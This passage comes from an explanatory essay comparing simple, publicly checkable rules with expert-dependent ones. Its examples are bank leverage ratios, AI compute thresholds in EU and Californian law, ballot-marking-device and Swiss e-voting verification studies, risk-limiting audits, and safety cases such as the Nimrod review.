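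Their figures also suggest that the risk weights contained real information. Among small banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with *higher* leverage ratios were more likely to fail. This looks odd until one notices that

leverage ratio = risk-weighted ratio × average risk weight.

If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with higher risk weights on average. The weights correctly marked those assets as riskier but seem to have understated how much riskier they were.

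Aikman and colleagues, a team from the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, repeated the test on 116 large banks, 42 of which failed, in 25 countries. For each measure, they found the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors. The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was about 4.15%. Of the banks that failed, 74% were below it, compared with 35% of those that survived, a difference of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio gave a difference of 22 points.

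A simple leverage ratio would have caught the Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue. Its ratio was 1.7%, although it looked comfortable when measured by its market value and weighted assets. The same test would have missed Wachovia, a US bank with a ratio of 5.6%. Wachovia's large holdings of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) helped bring it down, and a flat ratio treats those loans like any other asset.

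This evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Haldane and Madouros drew on preliminary results from two members of the team that wrote the later paper, and both tests used largely the same banks in the same crisis. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) also found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, but especially in 2008–2010, during that same crisis.

A more serious limitation is that the risk-weighted ratios banks reported for 2006 still used Basel I's few categories, as Aikman and colleagues note. The evidence from the crisis therefore compares a very simple measure with a fairly simple one, and it can't show how well banks' own models of their loans would have done.

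### When less information predicts better

Aikman and colleagues tested the models themselves in a simulation. They used records of bond defaults between 1920 and 2011 to generate 100 artificial loss histories, each 100,000 periods long, for a portfolio of business loans. They then calculated how much capital three sets of rules would have required in each period: Basel I, Basel II's standard weights, and a version of the own-model approach that estimated default rates from the previous five years.

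The own-model rules are meant to ensure that losses exceed a bank's capital only once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, losses exceeded capital about ten times as often. Under the two simpler rules, losses on the portfolio as a whole never exceeded capital.

The models did badly because they relied on only a few recent years of data. Suppose 1% of a group of borrowers default in most years, but 11% default in every tenth year. The true average is 2%. Just after a bad year, a bank that averages the last five years estimates 3%. Once the bad year drops out of its records, the estimate falls to 1%, and it is still 1% when the next bad year arrives. A fixed weight would not fall in this way, because it isn't re-estimated from recent defaults.

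This is an example of a general trade-off in statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a method's answers are on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another. A crude rule has a large bias because it ignores relevant facts, but little or no variance because it estimates few numbers or none. A detailed model has less bias but more variance, and with little data the variance can do more harm than the bias. Simple rules therefore have their best chance of outperforming detailed models when records are short and when long calm periods end in rare, extreme losses.

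The comparison unfairly favored the simple rules because they made banks hold more capital; the own-model approach required only about two-thirds as much. Aikman and colleagues corrected for this by scaling down the standard weights until average capital was the same, and the standard weights still did better. The models did better for the lowest-rated loans, where defaults are frequent enough to learn from. Losses on those loans exceeded capital in 30% of periods under Basel I and 6% under the models.

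The models roughly met their target when they used 20 years of records instead of five. So did a model with a floor, a fixed minimum for its estimate, except for the lowest-rated loans. Anyone can check a floor, and it prevents the model's worst error, an estimate that is too low, while still using the model's estimates above the minimum.

### What changes when the rule binds

These tests show which ratio would have given better warning of trouble, but regulators want a capital rule to make banks safer once they have to obey it. Before the crisis, most large banks outside North America faced no binding minimum leverage ratio, so a low ratio was probably a sign of how a bank's managers behaved. Once regulators enforce a minimum, reckless and careful managers alike will meet it, and the ratio will be a weaker sign of their behavior.

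A flat ratio also gives banks a reason to take more risk. Suppose our invented bank earns 2% a year on its government bonds and could earn 6% on business loans. If it moves the £20 million from bonds to loans, it earns an extra £0.8 million a year before losses, or 16% of its capital. Under the leverage ratio, it needs no extra capital to do this. Under the fixed weights, its weighted assets would rise to £80 million, so it would first need another £1.4 million of capital.

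Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Haldane and Madouros accepted the objection. They proposed putting the two ratios on a more equal footing, so that a bank couldn't satisfy one by exploiting the other.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues tested that remedy on 76 large banks, using 2006 figures. They combined the two capital ratios with the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's reliable funding with the amount its assets require. A bank failed the combined test if it fell below any of the three cut-offs. The leverage ratio alone did as well as the combination when the goal was to catch less than 80% of the banks that later failed. When the goal was higher, the combination raised fewer false alarms. Buckmann and colleagues think this higher range matters most, because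 missing a large failure costs society far more than investigating a healthy bank.

Combining the three measures also allowed a less strict cut-off for each. To catch 85% of the failures, the leverage ratio needed a cut-off of 5% on its own but only 4.15% in the combination. The cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio fell from 9% to 5.5%.

Some of this advantage is automatic. A researcher who picks three cut-offs with hindsight can always do at least as well as one who picks a single cut-off, because the two extra cut-offs can be set too low to matter. The results broadly held with figures from 2005, which is some reassurance, but those figures cover the same banks before the same crisis.

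Buckmann and colleagues also looked for signs of Goodhart's law. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis, while the leverage ratio was better in the rest of the world. The measure that regulators relied on less seems to have been the better predictor in each region. But regulators in North America enforced the risk-weighted ratio too, and Buckmann and colleagues acknowledge that banks there may have differed in other ways.

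### Simplifying the rules in 2026

Regulators added a leverage ratio after the crisis, in the Basel III agreement, but mostly as a backstop. By 2026 many of them wanted simpler rules. The European Central Bank endorsed 17 recommendations for simplification in December 2025, and US regulators asked for comments on their own proposals in March 2026.

Casellina, Castrén and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Basel III*, worked out when each capital rule matters. Let L be the minimum leverage ratio, R the minimum risk-weighted ratio and μ the average weight on risky assets. The leverage ratio is the stricter rule only if

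share of risky assets < L ÷ (R × μ).

With L = 3%, R = 12% and μ = 50%, the leverage ratio is the stricter rule for banks whose risky assets make up less than half the total. Of 87 large European banks at the end of 2024, 71 were closer to the risk-weighted limit than to the leverage limit, so the rule that outsiders can easily check is not what restrains most of these banks.

The same data give a reason to worry about this. Among the 32 banks that used standard weights, those with a larger share of risky assets also had more capital. The 55 that used their own models showed no such relationship, and every bank that combined very risky assets with very little capital was in this group. Casellina and colleagues suggest that some large international banks use the flexibility of their models to stay close to the limit. A more innocent explanation is that these banks hold the safer assets within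 the broad "risky" category. Someone would have to inspect the models to find out which explanation is right, and this need for inspection is a drawback of using models.

Simplifying bank capital rules has not meant relying more on the leverage ratio, the simple measure. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) proposed cutting the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25% to 3%. A new 0.25% buffer would make up the difference in normal times, and regulators could release it in a crisis. Together with other proposed changes, this would lower the leverage ratio that large UK banks need to maintain by about 0.2 percentage points.

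The Bank still defended having a leverage ratio, because it guards against mistakes in measuring risk. The Bank observed that UK banks' average risk weights had fallen. Some of the fall seems to reflect safer lending, but complex and opaque lending had also grown, and the Bank thought the leverage ratio might be especially useful for such lending.

### Why AI laws count calculations

Lawmakers faced a similar choice when singling out the most capable AI models. They set a legal trigger, called a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used in training. The alternative was to try to define dangerous capabilities, which only specialists can test for.

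Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to belong to a class with "systemic risk". Developers of models in this class have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model in this class itself, whatever the count. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and includes calculations from later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

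Developers can estimate the count before they start. For a language model, a common approximation is

training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the European line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be over.

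*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the features that made computation an attractive proxy for capability: it is quantifiable and detectable, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips. Nuclear treaty negotiators who counted missile launchers also wanted something large and countable. But a regulator who checks the number of calculations in a training run usually depends on the developer's own records, so this proxy is less easy to check than it first appears.

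Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training computation was the best available first filter because it rises with capability, is hard to reduce without giving something up, and is known early enough to act on. They did not think it could show how dangerous a model was. They said regulators should use it to decide which models to examine, and should base any demand for safeguards on what the examination finds.

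Sara Hooker argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year. She thought the link between computation and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast. In a passage that Ansari quotes, she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler's position is closer to Hooker's than it first appears. If crossing the threshold leads only to an examination, many false alarms are acceptable, because each one results only in some unnecessary testing. Heim and Koessler's case is therefore strongest on false alarms. It is a much weaker answer to Hooker's concern about dangerous models that never reach the threshold, because nobody examines those.

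### What the count leaves out

Suppose better algorithms cut the number of calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year (an assumed rate). A capability that took 10²⁵ calculations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. The threshold would no longer identify models with that capability, even though nobody had tried to avoid it.

Developers can also build on earlier work. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and keeps much of its ability. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to Ansari. California's rule adds the computation used for fine-tuning to the total. That stops a developer from splitting one long training run into two, but it does little about distillation.

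The newest gap comes from inference, the computation a model does when it is used. A model can often answer better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ calculations in training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could do more work on each answer. Training with 10²⁴ calculations would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. None of the legal regimes the paper compares imposes any duty based on inference.

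*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that includes both:

score = a × log(training calculations) + b × log(calculations at the time of use),

where a and b are weights that someone has to choose. If the weights are equal, a developer who trains with a hundredth of the computation gets the same score by using a hundred times as much for each answer. This would close the gap on paper. But users can vary how long a model works on each question, and they increasingly run small models on their own machines, where no regulator is counting. At the moment of release the second number may not exist yet.

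*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that someone monitors, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers would undermine the first condition if they learned to train one model across many small sites, and everything discussed so far in this section threatens the second.

Nobody can yet say how much protection is lost by relying on the count. Bank researchers could compare the ratios with dozens of failures, but there is no similar list of AI disasters with each model's training computation. Heim and Koessler's confidence and Hooker's doubts therefore both rest mainly on argument about how the technology works.

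### The European threshold in 2026

The European threshold also faces pressure from the other side, because it catches more and more models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had not committed to moving it, although the law requires it to do so when necessary.

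The two kinds of error call for opposite corrections. Raising the compute threshold would exempt ordinary models that happen to be large, but also more of the efficient models that are capable despite a low compute count. The power to designate individual models matters because changing the threshold can't fix both errors. That power depends on specialists' judgement, so the European rule combines a simple filter with an expert override.

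Crossing the threshold now has greater consequences for developers, because the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that they did not postpone these duties. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

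### Why proxies degrade

A proxy degrades fastest when people can easily change the number without changing the danger and gain a lot by doing so. Our invented bank could raise its return by 16 percentage points without changing its leverage ratio. A developer who distils a model may save money and avoid paperwork. Regulators can weaken the motive by attaching smaller consequences to the number, as Heim and Koessler wanted, but the rule then restrains developers and banks less.

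The usefulness of a simple measure also depends on whether the thing it counts has substitutes. A bank's losses come out of its capital whatever caused them, and £5 million absorbs the same loss today as it did in 1988. This remains true when banks game the ratio, although gaming may make larger losses more likely. AI developers can substitute better algorithms, borrowed models or longer reasoning for training computation. For this reason, I expect a threshold for training computation to lose its value sooner than a leverage ratio, even if no developer ever tries to evade it.

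A second measure can block the easiest evasions, as the fixed weights did when our bank tried to swap its bonds for loans. But such additions make a rule harder to check. Basel I was 30 pages long. Regulators trying to close its gaps wrote 347 pages in 2004 and had reached 616 by 2010, according to Haldane and Madouros. A compute threshold that also covered distillation and the compute a model uses when it runs would probably grow in the same way.

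Regulators can keep the check simple by revising the limit on a fixed schedule without changing the definition. Anyone who could check the old limit could then check the new one, although specialists would still have to choose each new limit and efficient models would still fall below it.

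## What lay people and specialists each fail to notice: electronic voting

Letting lay people or specialists check a system is useful only if they do the check and notice the faults. Electronic voting provides evidence about both groups, because researchers have altered printed ballots to see whether voters notice, and outside cryptographers have searched for faults in a system that was about to count real votes.

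### Voters who could check but didn't

Many American polling stations use ballot-marking devices (BMDs). A voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen, the device prints a paper ballot, and the voter takes it to a scanner that counts it. The printout resembles the paper slip that the German constitutional judges were willing to accept.

But a hacked device could show the right name on the screen and print a different one, and only the voter knows which name they chose. A recount can't expose this because the paper itself is wrong, as Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*

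To measure how often voters catch such a change, Bernhard and colleagues set up mock polling stations in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019. They bought real voting machines on eBay and reprogrammed them to misprint one of the 13 contests on every ballot. They told the 241 participants only that the study was about how easy a new type of voting technology was to use. An observer recorded which participants looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

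| Help given to voters | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a poll worker said the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a poll worker asked if they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
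| List of candidates to vote for, and told the paper was the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and asked if they had reviewed each choice | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign didn't help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. When a poll worker said the paper was the official record, nearly everyone looked at it, but most still missed the error or didn't report it.

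The list of candidates helped most, though only the last group, which had just 21 people, reported significantly more errors than the groups without help. The researchers had also picked the candidates at random, so participants may have been careful because they were following instructions about unfamiliar names. Voters who bring a list of their own favourites might check it less carefully.

Many participants seem to have thought they had finished voting when they left the touchscreen. One told a poll worker, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Psychologists call this a post-completion error, in which people forget a step that comes after they have achieved their main goal, such as taking the original out of a photocopier once they have their copies. Even among the twelve participants who wrote that they wanted a paper ballot or found it reassuring, only three noticed that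 theirs was wrong.

Even voters who see an error may not report it. Some participants blamed themselves for the misprint, and others said they wouldn't know what to do about one in a real election. Persuading every voter to check may also lengthen queues. Participants who noticed the misprint took an average of 121 seconds between printing and handing in their ballot, compared with 43 seconds for the rest.

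Later experiments suggest that voters can usually find the errors but seldom try. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, reached this conclusion from a similar mock election with 108 participants. When Kortum et al. (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from, the participants made only 4 mistakes in 1,440 contests.

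The best evidence that voters take little care even in real elections comes from a polling station where Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched them with their printouts. Appel reports in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* that half of the voters didn't inspect their printouts, and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

### How many voters have to notice

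Not every voter has to check, because each altered ballot could give the fraud away. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints to expect. If m is the reported margin of victory and d is the share of misprinted ballots that voters notice and correct, then the smallest fraud that could change the winner produces

share of voters who complain = m × d ÷ (2 × (1 − d)).

Suppose a million people vote and the margin is 0.5%, or 5,000 votes, so the attacker has to switch 2,500 votes. If voters correct 6.6% of the misprints, as they did without help in Ann Arbor, the attacker must misprint about 2,677 ballots, and about 177 voters will complain. If voters correct 86%, the attacker must misprint about 17,900 ballots, and more than 15,000 voters will complain. Better checking therefore exposes a larger share of the misprints and also forces the attacker to make more of them.

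In principle, 177 complaints could reveal the fraud. But if the voters are spread over 1,000 polling stations, most stations will receive no complaint, and the others will usually receive one, from a voter who may have pressed the wrong name. Officials have no practical way to prove that the device was at fault. Suppose that 500 voters in a million complain by mistake in a normal election (an invented figure). Only someone who had collected every report and knew the usual number would find a total of 677 odd. Bernhard and colleagues recommend keeping this kind of central record.

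Officials must also decide how many complaints justify action. With the same margin, if they investigate once 0.1% of voters complain, voters have to catch at least 29% of the misprints to trigger an investigation. If they rerun the election only when 1% complain, voters have to catch 80%. A lower threshold makes fraud easier to expose but also lets a small group of liars disrupt an honest election.

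Officials can greatly reduce this problem by giving the devices only to voters who need them. In Maryland, where most people mark paper ballots by hand, 1.8% of voters used the devices. To overturn a 0.5% margin there, an attacker would have to change about 14% of the ballots the devices printed. Voters would need to catch only 6.7% of the misprints for 1% of the people using the devices to complain, and the unprompted voters in Ann Arbor caught about that share.

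Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that paper ballots give no assurance unless they record votes accurately, and that hacking can corrupt a device's printout but not a voter's own pen marks. Wallach (2019) was more optimistic in *On the security of ballot marking devices*. He thought election officials could audit the devices well enough to keep their advantages, such as helping voters with disabilities. People also make mistakes when they mark ballots by hand. But Bernhard and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tests before or during an election can't reliably rule out misprinting, which is a serious difficulty for Wallach's audits. Limiting the devices to voters who benefit from them keeps most of the advantages he wanted to protect.

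### What a cryptographic system proves

Internet voting leaves no paper ballot for the voter to read, so designers use cryptography to provide other checks. In Switzerland, each voter receives a sheet by post with a different code for each possible answer. The voter's computer encrypts and sends the vote, and the voting system sends back a code. If it matches the code printed beside the answer they chose, the voter has evidence that their computer didn't change the vote.

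When voting closes, a series of computers shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. The people or machines that hold the secret keys then decrypt the votes. At each step, the computers produce a mathematical proof that they didn't add, remove or change any votes. Under the strongest version of this idea, anyone can download the proofs and check them with an existing program or one they write themselves.

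A proof of correct decryption is rather like an exam with a surprise question. A key holder who decrypted the votes honestly can answer any of a vast number of possible questions without revealing the key, but a cheat can prepare an answer to only one. If there were a billion possible questions, the cheat would have a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

The program calculates the question by hashing the claim that the key holder wants to prove, so nobody has to ask it in person. If the key holder changes the claim, the hash changes and so does the question, so they can't choose a false claim to suit a question they already know.

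### The flaw in the Swiss proofs

The Swiss Post system used a version of this method from the Spanish company Scytl. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, found that its program calculated the question incorrectly because it left part of the claim out of the hash. A cheat could learn the question first, then adjust the missing part to fit a prepared answer, producing a false proof that passed verification.

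A dishonest decryption service could have used the flaw to turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count. Many unreadable votes might have looked suspicious, but the official check would have confirmed that the decryption was correct. A longer paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, also called *How not to prove your election outcome*, described failures in the checks on individual votes as well. Voters can easily use the code sheet, but what a matching code means depends on cryptography that few of them can assess.

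Swiss Post published the source code in February 2019 and invited hackers to attack the system. On 12 March, Lewis and colleagues reported a different flaw, which Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern had each found independently. The report on false decryption proofs followed on 25 March. Swiss Post said that the flaw reported on 12 March had already been identified in 2017, but that Scytl had not completely corrected it.

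Outside specialists found in weeks what the system's makers and reviewers had failed to find or fix over years. Publishing the code made this possible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will look. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed in public code for years. The Swiss code attracted unusual attention because the system was new and important to a democracy, and outsiders had been invited to attack it.

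Most of the voters in Ann Arbor could have found the error if they had looked carefully. The specialists in Switzerland missed a flaw that was hard to find even for people who were looking, because a missing input to a hash has no visible effect while everyone is honest. Reminders can help voters, but a system like the Swiss one needs more independent reviewers and someone to make sure engineers finish the repairs.

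### Locked ballot boxes

Switzerland stopped its trials after the 2019 discoveries and restarted them in 2023 under new federal rules. Swiss Post's latest public test found one high-risk issue but no critical flaws, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

The system's most damaging failure this year was an electronic ballot box that officials could not open, a problem unrelated to false proofs. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that after the national votes of 8 March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt tried three USB sticks with the correct code, and none worked. As a result, 2,048 votes, mostly from Swiss citizens living abroad, went uncounted. The canton said the fault was in its own access to the system, not in Swiss Post's software.

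Basel suspended its trial until at least the end of 2026. The cantonal parliamentary motion *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, 2026) pointed out that this left blind and partially sighted people unable to vote independently.

Other cantons have continued with online voting. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026) reports that the federal government has allowed Neuchâtel to run trials until November 2028, and that about 222,000 voters nationwide could be eligible to vote online on 29 November 2026. Geneva also wants to return to online voting, using Swiss Post's system instead of its own, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026).

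The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the world's leading association of cryptographers, locked itself out of an election a few months before Basel did. It used a system called Helios to fill several posts in 2025, and gave three members of its election committee one secret key each. Decrypting the result required all three keys. The IACR couldn't obtain the result because one of the three members had irretrievably lost their key, according to its statement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*.

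The IACR annulled the election and held another. heise online's *WTF* reports that the association would now require only two of the three keys, and that Moti Yung, who lost the key, gave up his role as a key holder.

Suppose each of three key holders independently has a 2% chance of losing their key (an invented figure). If the election needs all three keys, it fails about 6% of the time (1 − 0.98³). If any two keys are enough, it fails only about 0.1% of the time, because at least two people have to lose theirs. But then two dishonest key holders can read people's votes, rather than three.

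This was a serious operational failure, but it didn't produce a false result. Everyone could see that there was no result, and the members could vote again. An overseer can recover much more easily from a visible failure like this than from a control that fails while seeming to work. Basel's voters, however, learned of the problem too late to vote by other means.

The keys mainly protect the secrecy of votes. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira note that independent people can verify the result of such an election as often as they like without access to any secrets, but voters have to rely on the key holders to protect their privacy. They also found that key holders often don't understand the job. Many press the buttons they are told to, on equipment from a single supplier, so three key holders may give little more protection than one.

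Neuchâtel plans to have a commission of cantonal parliamentarians watch the decryption and the count. The members would notice if the ballot box didn't open, but they could not tell a false proof, like the one Lewis and colleagues built, from a true one.

### Checking the result instead of the machine

A voting system has software independence if people can detect any software error or attack that changes the reported winner. The software may still contain faults. Cryptographic proofs can in principle provide software independence, but the Swiss flaw shows how a mistake in the proofs can remove it. Bernhard and colleagues wrote that a paper record that voters can verify was the only known way to achieve software independence robustly.

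Paper ballots are of little use if nobody compares them with the computer's count. A risk-limiting audit makes this comparison using a random sample of ballots. Officials first choose a risk limit, the largest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner. Colorado, Nevada and Rhode Island had made such audits compulsory statewide by the time the Ann Arbor study was published.

Suppose the computers report that Anna beat Ben by 55% to 45%, and officials choose a risk limit of 5%. In one common method, they draw ballots at random, returning each to the pile before they draw the next, and keep a score that starts at 1. A ballot for Anna multiplies the score by 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1, and a ballot for Ben multiplies it by 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. After a ballots for Anna and b for Ben,

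score = 1.1ᵃ × 0.9ᵇ.

Officials confirm the result as soon as the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the first 600 ballots include 330 for Anna and 270 for Ben, the score is about 20.2 and the audit can end. If the split is 320 to 280, the score is only about 2.7, so they have to draw more ballots. When the reported percentages are right, the audit needs about 608 ballots on average. If the score stays low, officials eventually count every ballot by hand.

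The risk limit follows from a fact about gambling. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If Anna and Ben had really tied, each ballot would be a fair bet, equally likely to raise the score by 10% or lower it by 10%. If Ben had really won, the bets would be worse than fair. So the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming Anna's victory when she didn't win.

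The sample doesn't have to grow with the electorate, so about 600 ballots are enough in a city of 100,000 voters or a country of 50 million. A closer result requires a larger sample, and at 51% to 49% the same method needs about 15,000 ballots on average.

This kind of audit also uses people's attention better than asking every voter to look for misprints. A few people examine several hundred ballots as their only task, and the experiment by Kortum et al. suggests that people compare ballots very accurately when required to. But the audit can only check the result against the paper ballots. If a hacked device printed Anna's name on ballots meant for Ben and the voters didn't notice, the audit would confirm her victory.

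### What a citizen can check in an audit

Citizens can check much of the audit themselves. They can watch officials roll dice to choose the ballots, read each ballot as an official holds it up, and work out the score on a phone. If they get a different score, they can point to the ballot where the two calculations first differed.

Other parts take more skill. A program usually turns the dice rolls into a list of ballots. Anyone can rerun it, but only a programmer can tell whether it chooses fairly. Most people can follow the fair-bets argument when there are two candidates, but a contest with several winners calls for a statistician. Because these specialists work from public numbers and published methods, a losing candidate can hire other specialists to repeat the work.

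The hardest part for one citizen to check is whether the ballots in the room are the ones people cast. If someone removed or replaced some of them before the audit began, the arithmetic would not reveal it. A citizen can look for broken seals but has to rely on other observers for the places they couldn't watch, as in an ordinary paper count.

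## Whether decision-makers understand the safety cases they accept

Officials who have to approve a reactor, a military aircraft or an AI model usually get a safety case, often written by the organisation seeking approval. Most officials can read it, but it is hard to tell whether they understand it well enough to rely on it. By contrast, a losing candidate who doubts an election audit can hire a statistician to repeat the calculations.

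### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the train will not hit the barrier" for the AI-driven train in the braking example. The authors divide the top claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and give evidence for each. Good authors also list defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if justified.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
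|---|---|---|
| The monitor applies the brakes in time | A calculation from speed and distance | The speed sensor may read too low |
| The brakes slow the train by 5 metres per second every second | 200 test stops, all successful | Every test took place on dry track |
| The AI can't interfere with the monitor | The two run on separate computers | Engineers update both over the same network |

Someone who knows nothing about railways can check much of this. They can ask why nobody tested the brakes in winter, or notice that no sub-claim covers a power cut. They can also spot contradictions, such as a timetable that allows 25 metres per second when the test stops began at only 20.

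Decision-makers will find it much harder to judge whether the evidence is sound. Brakes that fail once in every 100 stops would still pass 200 test stops in a row about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰, if failures are independent), so 200 successful stops are weaker evidence than they may seem. Decision-makers would also need a brake engineer to tell them whether worn brake pads would perform like the new ones in the tests. A computer can check any part of the argument that is a formal proof, but most safety cases consist mainly of tests, experience and judgement.

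### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. In the official review of the accident, published in 2009, the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed or leaked into a bay beside the wing and ignited on an exposed part of a duct carrying very hot air.

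The Nimrod's safety case should have exposed the duct, which had been a fire hazard for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, completed the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but its representatives presented the work as complete at a meeting without telling the project team how many hazards were in this state. QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports. The project team, which had left the task to a fairly junior member of staff, then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated the risk of a fire from the duct as tolerable.

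Haddon-Cave thought these failures happened mainly because everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, as it had flown for over 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. Three organisations gave little more protection than one because all three shared this assumption.

Only an engineer who knew the aircraft could have seen that the rating for the duct was wrong. But anyone could have asked how many hazards were still open, and the answer would have shown that the work was unfinished. The Nimrod safety case is a poor example of one that was too technical for its readers, because the people responsible failed to make even the checks that need no expertise.

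### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, used the Nimrod in a 2011 paper to criticise safety cases in general. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to explain away the rest. Leveson argued that engineers will do this even more if their job is to argue that a system is safe. She thought they should instead try to show that it is unsafe, which is how safety engineers traditionally look for hazards.

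One reply is to make the search for objections part of the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to argue against their own claims and record any doubts that remain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds questions meant to catch arguments that seem coherent only because they omit awkward parts. These include whether a safety case's authors have excluded inconvenient facts or played down dissent, and whether the argument works only because they have drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly.

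Defenders of safety cases can also point out that engineers who believe an aircraft is safe may search for hazards half-heartedly too, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the operators write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind people what they were for.

These replies show that a safety case doesn't have to be one-sided, but they don't remove the incentive Leveson described. Authors who must list objections to their own work can pick weak ones. Giving that job to a separate team and rewarding it for finding faults would help. Researchers could test Leveson's claim by planting the same faults in two sets of documents, one arguing that a system is safe and the other listing ways it could fail, and counting how many faults reviewers find in each.

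### Britain's nuclear reset

Britain's nuclear industry has relied on safety cases for decades, but a government taskforce recently concluded that they had lost their purpose. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommends returning them to their original role as documents for the organisations that run nuclear sites, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval" (Recommendation 5). The criticism resembles Haddon-Cave's, although no disaster prompted it.

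The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) acted on this in June 2026 by replacing two of the guides its inspectors use to assess safety cases with a single guide, TAG-001. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, the new guide removes unnecessary detail so that inspectors can concentrate on what matters for risk. ONR also wants operators to use their safety cases in daily work, and planned to revise its broader safety principles later that year.

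An operator's manager is more likely to understand a short safety case that staff use every day than a very long one written for inspectors. If staff rely on it to decide which valve to close, they may also notice when it is wrong.

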